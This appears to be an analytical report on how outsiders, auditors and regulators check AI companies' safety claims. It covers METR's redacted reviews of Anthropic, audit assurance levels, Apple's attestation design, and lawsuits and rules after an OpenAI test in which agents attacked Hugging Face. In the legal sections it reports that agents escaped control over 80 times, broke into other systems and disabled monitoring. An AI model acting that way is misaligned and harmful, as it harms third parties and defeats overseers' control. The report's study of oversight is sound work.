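| Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, one staff interview, and ten working days of access to the model with its reasoning visible | Could review and edit |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Research acceleration assessment, November | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Could redact non-public information, and did |

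METR published its October review, which was based on one document, without redactions. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research is useful to competitors. But the redactions left readers with METR's main conclusions and without most of the evidence for them.

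METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If an evaluator can't disclose redactions, readers can't distinguish a report with nothing removed from one with a serious problem removed. Because METR could, the absence of a warning is some evidence that no serious problem was removed. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and readers can't check.

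Press coverage made the new access sound simpler than it was. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) stressed that Anthropic could not veto METR's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) stressed that the company could require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both points are accurate, and the November assessment shows how much a company can remove without a veto.

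### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts would check a company's safety and security claims using its confidential information. They argue that publishing more information is not enough to verify these claims. Public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test, show whether its result holds in other settings, or reveal that somebody softened an unfavourable finding. Some of the missing details should stay secret, and others mean little to non-specialists.

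They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, on information that the company provides | Mainly findings about a particular system | The best current practice, and a proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more access to non-public information | Findings about risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
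| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions | Findings about more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Least | Ruling out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

OpenAI's promise to keep temporary chats for no more than 30 days shows how the levels might differ. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the deletion rules and ask engineers how they work. At the second, the auditor might plant test chats and search the storage systems for them on day 31. At the top level, the auditor would have to rule out deception by showing that no other copy existed anywhere, including on systems nobody had mentioned. This is much harder, which helps explain why nobody can yet offer the top level.

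Depending on the level, access could include a model's internal workings, its training process, records of decisions, staff interviews and the company's allocation of computing power. The allocation of computing power could reveal a large training run that staff failed to mention, because the run would still have used a lot of chips. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to a few auditors on its premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them.

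Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover models that a company uses only internally, and to expire when the facts behind them change. The Hugging Face attack supports both ideas. It began in an internal test, so an audit of only OpenAI's products could have missed it. The full audit report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public would get a summary or redacted version.

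Several of the proposal's roughly 45 contributors work for organisations, including METR, that could gain from more auditing. The paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Its case against relying on public documents is still convincing, because METR's reviews found the kind of softened or incomplete evidence the paper describes.

### Objections to outside auditors

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges says he thinks METR cannot serve this purpose at Anthropic. Gyges cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

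Despite this objection, METR's criticisms are still good evidence, because a friendly reviewer has no obvious reason to call a report "far from adequate". METR's agreement that the risk was low deserves more doubt, because a bias toward Anthropic would favor that conclusion.

Payment raises a similar problem. METR does not accept cash from AI developers for its work, but it accepts free use of their models, and Gyges points out that this is worth money. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme received its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. This is a looser connection than a fee. Gyges suspects that the money was always intended for METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

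The usual alternative is for the company to pay its auditor, as in financial accounting, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. In the meantime, they want auditors to disclose financial relationships. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They propose a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

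Gyges also doubts that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company with thousands. Anthropic's first scan for incidents flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Six people spending one minute on each would need nearly 13 years of eight-hour working days. Sampling would not help much with rare events. If each of the four incidents were in a single transcript, a random sample of 3,000 flagged transcripts would have about one chance in 770 of including any of the incidents. Auditors therefore have to rely on automated searches, often with the company's tools, and should test those tools by planting known incidents.

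Anthropic could revoke METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel a government supervisor. METR may therefore hesitate to publish something that could lead Anthropic to end its access. A fixed-term contract would reduce this risk, as would a law giving regulators the power to demand records.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly independent auditor. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor can cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark because training taught it to pass the benchmark. Auditors therefore have to rely on judgement, and if their reasons stay secret, other researchers can't correct that judgement or build a standard on it.

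This objection is strong for questions such as "is the catastrophic risk low?", where METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very uncertain about the redacted evidence. It is much weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a monitor was running during a hacking test on 8 July. An auditor with the logs can give a definite answer without publishing them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. A recipe for a weapon should stay secret indefinitely, but commercial secrets lose value with time, so a company could agree to release some redacted evidence after a year or two.

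### The auditors due by the end of December

Most large American developers have now promised some outside scrutiny. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside auditors: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division makes Grok. The companies have until 31 December, a deadline Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

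More is known about Anthropic's plans than about the others'. In October, it began giving METR's team access similar to an employee's, with company equipment and office space, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, so outsiders should ask whether each of these organizations also does business with it.

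Anthropic describes the Accord's pledge as a commitment to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording doesn't specify what an auditor may see or whether it must publish anything. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm to read a few policies and report privately to management.

On 1 January, outsiders will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor. The auditors' contracts will be more useful, because three terms would tell readers most of what they need to know: whether the auditor can choose what to examine, whether the company can block publication, and whether the auditor can say that something important is missing. Companies could publish these terms without revealing secrets.

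### Building a service that outsiders can check

When an auditor checks a company's claims, the public has to trust the auditor rather than the company. For some privacy claims, a company can instead build its service so that users' devices do part of the checking. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes a service of the same name that works this way and handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac.

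The process starts with Apple publishing the software image for each version that runs on the servers, so that researchers can inspect it for code that would store or leak a request. Anyone can also compute the image's hash, which changes if the software does.

Apple enters the hash in a public log that it can add to but not quietly edit. The log has a summary code computed from all its entries. If Apple removed or altered an old entry, the code would no longer match, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy could prove the change.

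The log doesn't show which version a particular server is running, so Apple uses hardware for that. Each server has a security chip designed never to release its secret key. In a process called attestation, the hardware hashes the software as the server starts and signs a statement containing the hash and an encryption key for that server.

Before sending a request, the user's device checks the signature and looks for the hash in the log. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the request so that only attested servers can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.

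If Apple ran server software that secretly kept copies of users' data and left it out of the log, devices would refuse to use the server. If Apple logged the software, researchers could eventually find the copying code. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after logging software to publish it, so the copying could go unnoticed for a while, but the log would preserve evidence that ordinary cloud services don't give outsiders.

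| Privacy claim | What outsiders can check | What they must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The server keeps no copy of a request | The published software | That somebody has read it well enough to notice a flaw |
| Apple's staff can't read requests on the server | Whether the software contains tools for doing so | The chips, and Apple's control over how it makes and installs them |
| The device sends requests only to approved servers | The device's traffic and parts of its software | The rest of the device's software |
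| Apple can't link a request to the user's network address | That the request goes through another company's relay | That Apple and the relay don't combine their records |
| Another company's chatbot protects a request that the user passes on to it | Nothing in this design | That company |

Hardware proof can also fail. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the memory traffic of servers with Intel and AMD processors, and used it to extract attestation keys. Someone with such a key can make an untrustworthy server look genuine. The attack did not target Apple's chips, and it requires physical access to the machine. But a cloud company has that access to all its own servers, and its promise is the one users want to check.

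The design also has a safety drawback, because a company can't investigate abuse if its servers keep no record of conversations. OpenAI keeps copies of temporary chats for this purpose. A developer could instead run an automatic abuse check inside the sealed server and let out only a warning. Researchers could then read the published software to see what triggers the warning and what it contains, but abusers could read it too.

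Attestation could help outsiders check the safety claim that the model answering users is the one in the system card, which black-box testing can't settle. The developer would publish a hash of the tested model's weights, and the server would prove that it had loaded weights with the same hash, without outsiders needing to see them. A match would not show that the tests were good, but an outsider who found a failure could prove that it came from the model the developer had called safe.

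## How regulators can act on outside findings

Proof that a company's claim is false has legal consequences only if someone with legal authority acts on it. On 16 November 2026, four months after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over it in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. Bonta alleges that they knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it.

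### The evidence in California's case

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies mostly on evidence that was already public, and adds what OpenAI told the state's investigators.

| Allegation | Where it comes from | What OpenAI could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | Reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face | Very little |
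| OpenAI ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before | OpenAI's August report | Whether a careful company would have stopped the tests |
| Agents broke into other systems, including foreign government databases that hold health information | OpenAI and outside parties | How serious each case was |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI's own report | Whether this shows neglect or good detection |
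| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's admission to the attorney general's office | What counts as losing control |
| OpenAI withheld details from investigators | The office's own dealings with OpenAI | Whether the state was entitled to more |
| OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety | Bonta's inference from the rest | Most of it, unless internal messages or testimony support it |

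The office makes all its factual allegations on "information and belief", even the allegation that the attack happened, which OpenAI admits. So the phrase doesn't help readers tell strong allegations from weak ones.

At least one allegation fits badly with the public record. The office writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI has publicly said that an alert about its own network started the investigation. It may have told investigators something different, but its lawyers will presumably raise the discrepancy.

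The figure of 80 is the most important new fact because it came out through the investigation. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew about, a share outsiders can't normally measure. That share may understate OpenAI's openness, since some of the other cases could still have been under review.

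OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address misaligned behaviour since July, and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, offers some support for his second point, noting that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they test. This shared weakness does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled the public, but it is more relevant to the charge that the testing was unfair, because a judge may ask what a careful developer would have done.

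The case is at its earliest stage, and the allegations are untested. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving the papers to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

### The laws behind the suit

Bonta relies on two old, general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To win on the fraudulent branch, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that anyone was deceived. For example, a judge could find OpenAI's March article on monitoring misleading even though OpenAI never strictly promised in it to monitor hacking tests. OpenAI could reply that few ordinary customers read such technical articles.

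The law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a judge treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be up to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each misled user as a violation, the penalty for misleading a million users would be up to $5 billion. California courts have discretion over how to count violations. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, they counted individual misleading communications, and an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million in 2022. Bonta also wants restitution, the surrender of profits and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

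His other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with a right that a whole community shares. The known damage in July was to particular companies, so the state argues that any product connected to the internet could be at risk next time. OpenAI can reply that a possible future attack does not yet interfere with anyone's rights. Nuisance suits can also take many years. Californian counties and cities sued lead-paint manufacturers on this theory in 2000 and settled in 2019.

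Four days before Bonta's suit, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their evidence is weaker. The introduction to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites New York Times, BBC and ABC News articles for the incidents it describes. These hardly belong in one category, since they range from unauthorised access to an Australian health database to bypassing a paywall around vote counts in Georgia. Press reports can justify filing a suit, but at trial the plaintiffs would need the records or witnesses behind them.

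Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so under this law they must also have lost money or property themselves, and they can't collect civil penalties. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet the loss requirement if it had to divert resources to respond to the conduct it complains about. If the judge finds that these groups did not, the suit will fail before anyone examines the evidence.

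### The steps and the proof each one needs

Getting from an outside finding to a remedy can take five steps. In California's case, the attorney general has acted on public reports and demanded records, but no court has yet made a finding or ordered a remedy.

| Step | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Complaint or alert | A specific allegation that officials can follow up |
| The regulator's own test | A recorded method that the company can examine and challenge |
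| Order to keep and produce records | A lawful inquiry and a request relevant to it, without proof of a violation |
| Legal finding | In most US civil cases, proof that the violation is more likely than not |
| Remedy | A finding, or the company's agreement, and a measure in proportion to the harm |

Anyone can send a complaint to an attorney general. It needs little proof, because it is only a request for officials to look into the matter. A useful complaint quotes the company's promise, gives the date and describes a test that others can run.

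Retesting outside findings greatly reduces the risk of accusing an honest company. In the earlier example, a test that caught 30% of false claims and flagged 5% of true ones produced ten accusations, four of them wrong. If a regulator checked all ten with a better test that catches 95% of false claims and flags 1% of true ones, it would confirm on average 5.7 of the six correct accusations and 0.04 of the four wrong ones, so more than 99% of the confirmed accusations would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes. If the outsider misread the company's promise and the regulator adopts the same reading, both tests will be wrong.

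US regulators can demand records before they have proof of a violation. The Supreme Court held in 1950 that an agency may investigate on suspicion alone, or just to check that a company is obeying the law, as long as its demand is relevant and not too vague. California Attorney General Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026)).

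OpenAI responded to the subpoena with what Bonta's office calls "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. A regulator that gets such a response can ask a judge to enforce the subpoena, or it can sue and use discovery. Bonta sued after less than seven weeks, so he still has to obtain the missing documents before trial.

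An order to preserve records should come as early as possible, because companies routinely delete logs. If a company kept its test logs for only 30 days, logs from 8 July would be gone by 7 August, weeks before the state announced its formal investigation. OpenAI evidently keeps some records longer, since it later searched millions of past runs. In the US, a company must stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

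At the final stage, the state must show that every element of the violation is more likely than not to be true. This is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction, but a good deal of outside evidence, such as a null result or a suspicious change of policy, still doesn't meet it.

### South Korea's test of DeepSeek

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took about three months to go from first questioning DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot developer, to issuing a finding and a remedy against it. DeepSeek launched its app in the country in January 2025. The commission sent the company questions at the end of that month and analysed the app while it waited for answers. Outside researchers were also analysing the app, and in early February the security company NowSecure reported that the iPhone version sent data to servers belonging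 to Volcano Engine, a cloud business of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

The commission found that the app communicated with other companies and that DeepSeek's privacy policy was inadequate. On the commission's recommendation, DeepSeek stopped new downloads in South Korea on 15 February while the investigation continued. People who already had the app could still use it.

On 24 April the commission announced that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. It had also sent Volcano Engine the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's services to improve security and the app's interface, and that it had stopped sending the prompts on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed and to establish a proper legal basis for sending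 data abroad. Downloads resumed a few days later.

The commission could ask DeepSeek about things a traffic capture can't show, such as why it had sent the prompts to Volcano Engine and whether Volcano Engine had kept them. It could then order a remedy. But it had no easy way to verify from Seoul that a company in Beijing had deleted the prompts.

The case was also unusually simple. Transferring data abroad without consent or disclosure was itself a violation, so the commission did not have to prove that anyone misused the prompts. By contrast, a regulator testing whether a model is "safe" would have to define "safe" before its measurements had any legal effect.

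### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and gives California officials more exact rules to enforce. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that earn more than $500 million a year.

These companies must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also publish a report on the risks and testing of each new frontier model. They regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models, as the law requires, but the public doesn't get these. The law's ban on misleading safety statements, with its good-faith exemption, applies to them too.

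The law makes a developer's voluntary promise to follow its framework legally binding, so an outsider's comparison of documents, such as the one in the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, can be evidence of a violation. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the main duties cover.

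SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents to the office too. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic" event, one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

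The July attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it, and added that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That exclusion may be narrower than KQED suggests. It applies to a fourth type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts this behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets, not escapes from its own network. It is harder to say whether the July agents deceived OpenAI or only exploited a flaw in its systems. The office's complaint refers generally to models that conceal their misbehaviour from monitors, but its heading does not list SB 53.

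In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its request for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but a monitoring requirement alone would not make developers report what they find. Unless the legislature also changed the definition of a reportable incident, OpenAI could have detected the July attack on the first day and still had no obligation under SB 53 to tell anybody.

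Darren Kimura, head of AI Squared, warns that such rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The revenue threshold addresses much of this concern, as long as the legislature applies the new duties only to companies above it.

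### The European Union's powers

The European Commission can do several things that California's attorney general can't, including running its own tests on a model. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

An outside finding can reach the Commission's AI Office through the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. The panel may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for concern. Researchers outside the panel can't issue one, so they would have to persuade its members to do so. Companies that build products on a model can complain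 to the office directly.

The Commission can then require the developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. With this access, it could run tests that outsiders can't, such as checking that the model users get is the one described in the system card.

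If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit for a company with revenue of €20 billion would be €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a mistake made despite reasonable care should not lead to one. Supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request is itself punishable, even if the model turns out to be safe, but the same error in a blog post might not be.

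The fining power was four months old at the start of December 2026, and a fine within its first year would be quick by the Commission's standards. The Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, the first fine under that law.

The EU also sets a lower threshold for reporting incidents. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI signed, a developer should send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a systemic-risk model within five days of learning of it. The July attack seems to fit that description much better than it fits California's definition. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, and that at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

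### Rules that put the burden on the company

All these procedures are slow partly because officials have to find evidence that the company already holds. Two older bodies of law reduce this problem by requiring the company to have the evidence ready.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim. The evidence required depends on factors such as the type of claim, the harm if it is false, the cost of testing it and what experts in the field would expect. An advertiser that claims a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", must have that proof. Evidence gathered after the advertisement ran does not undo the violation.

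The rule would simplify the dispute over OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor. An outsider who sends both models the same jailbreaks must defend the choice of prompts, whereas the FTC could ask OpenAI which tests it had completed by 3 September 2026, when it published the claim. If the case went to court, OpenAI would have to show what evidence it had relied on, but the FTC would still have to prove that this evidence was inadequate.

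The FTC requires companies to have evidence for their advertising claims, and it has enforced this rule against an AI company. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, independent testing put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, barely better than guessing, because its developers had trained it to classify academic writing. The outside test revealed the problem, but the alleged violation was lacking evidence for the claim. Workado settled, agreeing to make no such claims without reliable evidence, to keep that evidence and to notify customers.

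California's business code lets the attorney general demand the facts behind an advertising claim up to a year after the claim last appeared. Private plaintiffs don't have this power. In 2003 a state appeals court ruled that they must prove a claim false and can't just allege that the advertiser has no support for it. A campaign group that doubts a safety claim may therefore achieve more by asking the attorney general to make the demand than by suing.

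The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further for personal data. Companies must follow its principles, which include limits on how long they store data, and must be able to demonstrate that they do. This could apply to OpenAI's promise to keep temporary chats for no more than 30 days, which outsiders can't test. A user in the EU can complain to a national data protection authority, which can then require OpenAI to show its deletion rules and records of how it applied them, and can inspect its systems. If OpenAI could not demonstrate that it deletes the chats, that would itself be a breach.

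The EU's Court of Justice applied this duty in a 2023 case about hackers who stole millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. It ruled that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate, but that a successful attack does not by itself show they weren't. The same reasoning would be fair to OpenAI. Its agents' escape in July does not conclusively prove that its safeguards were inadequate, but OpenAI is the party that can show what those safeguards were.

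Records that a company creates to demonstrate compliance can be wrong. A deletion program may run every night, as its log records, but miss some copies of the data, so an authority should test a sample.

### Weak complaints and inexperienced regulators

Many complaints come from people who want a company to lose. The Midas Project campaigns against OpenAI's conduct, several of the nonprofits that sued in November want less AI development, and attorneys general are elected, so they may have political motives. Companies can fairly object that large numbers of such complaints waste officials' time and damage reputations before anyone has checked the facts.

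A complainant's motive matters much less once the regulator has repeated the test, since a capture of DeepSeek's traffic shows the same thing whoever requested it. Motive matters more when the evidence is a selection of incidents or documents, because a hostile complainant may leave out those that favour the company. Regulators could discourage weak complaints by publishing a list of the evidence they need, such as exact wording, dates, raw results and any tests that found nothing. They could also ask the company for its side before announcing an investigation.

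Limited expertise is a more serious problem. An office that can't judge a test can't tell a strong complaint from a weak one, and may depend on the company's engineers to explain the evidence. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that Bonta is building in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program". The European Commission can appoint outside experts. Neither is likely to match the staff of the companies it supervises, but both can answer many useful questions through ordinary investigative work, such as recording an app's traffic or asking for a dated test report.

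Some violations will surface only through complaints, however skilled the regulator is. Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what anyone checks. They note that nobody can tell from a model whether its developer correctly reported data workers' pay. Workers and data suppliers would know, so they may have to be the ones who ask for a check.

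### Whether enforcement makes companies say less

Bonta's suit also shows companies that the failures they publish can be used against them. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, and a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. An attorney general would have less to quote against a competitor that published neither. OpenAI's lawyers may now want to review the next such report much more cautiously.

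Without other measures, companies probably won't keep disclosing incidents voluntarily under this pressure. Mandatory reporting would remove some of the disadvantage of disclosing, because a competitor that stayed silent would be breaking the law. Officials can also treat a company more leniently for incidents it published promptly and more severely for those it hid. In OpenAI's case, they would treat the 27 published incidents differently from the rest. Bonta has not offered this leniency, although judges can consider a company's conduct when they set penalties.

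Companies may also challenge the disclosure laws in court. A California law that took effect on the same day as SB 53 requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data that include twelve kinds of information. The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that xAI sued three days before the law took effect to have it declared unconstitutional. If courts accept such challenges, regulators will have to rely more on general laws against deception, which apply only to companies that choose to make claims.

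### Protecting the people who test

Critics can also face legal demands. In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode, which had supported SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the company had asked for his group's communications with journalists and congressional offices about OpenAI's restructuring.

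OpenAI replied that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics, some of whom had taken positions in the case. Asking about funding was reasonable in a lawsuit against a competitor. The demands Calvin and Johnston described went much further, and answering them could expose confidential sources. A small group may also have to pay lawyers to resist, though a judge can narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden. Both groups denied that Musk funded them.

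Testers also risk account bans and claims that they broke the terms of service or anti-hacking law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two protections. Developers would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing flaws responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend those people's accounts (a technical safe harbour). Developers can't easily tell researchers from attackers by their prompts, so universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals against bans.

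One objection to protecting outside researchers is that criminals would pose as them. Approving researchers in advance would address much of this problem, and anyone who publishes or uses dangerous outputs could lose protection. But if developers control approval, they could exclude their harshest critics.

A safe harbour that developers promise voluntarily is weaker than one set in law, because they can withdraw it. EU law already gives qualifying researchers access to large platforms' public data, and X's €120 million fine was partly for obstructing them. The AI Act has no equivalent right for people who test models. Neither kind of safe harbour would have stopped OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, which sought documents for a lawsuit and did not accuse the nonprofits of anything. To prevent such subpoenas, legislators would have to limit what a company can demand from critics who are not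 parties to the case, as many US states already limit demands for journalists' sources.
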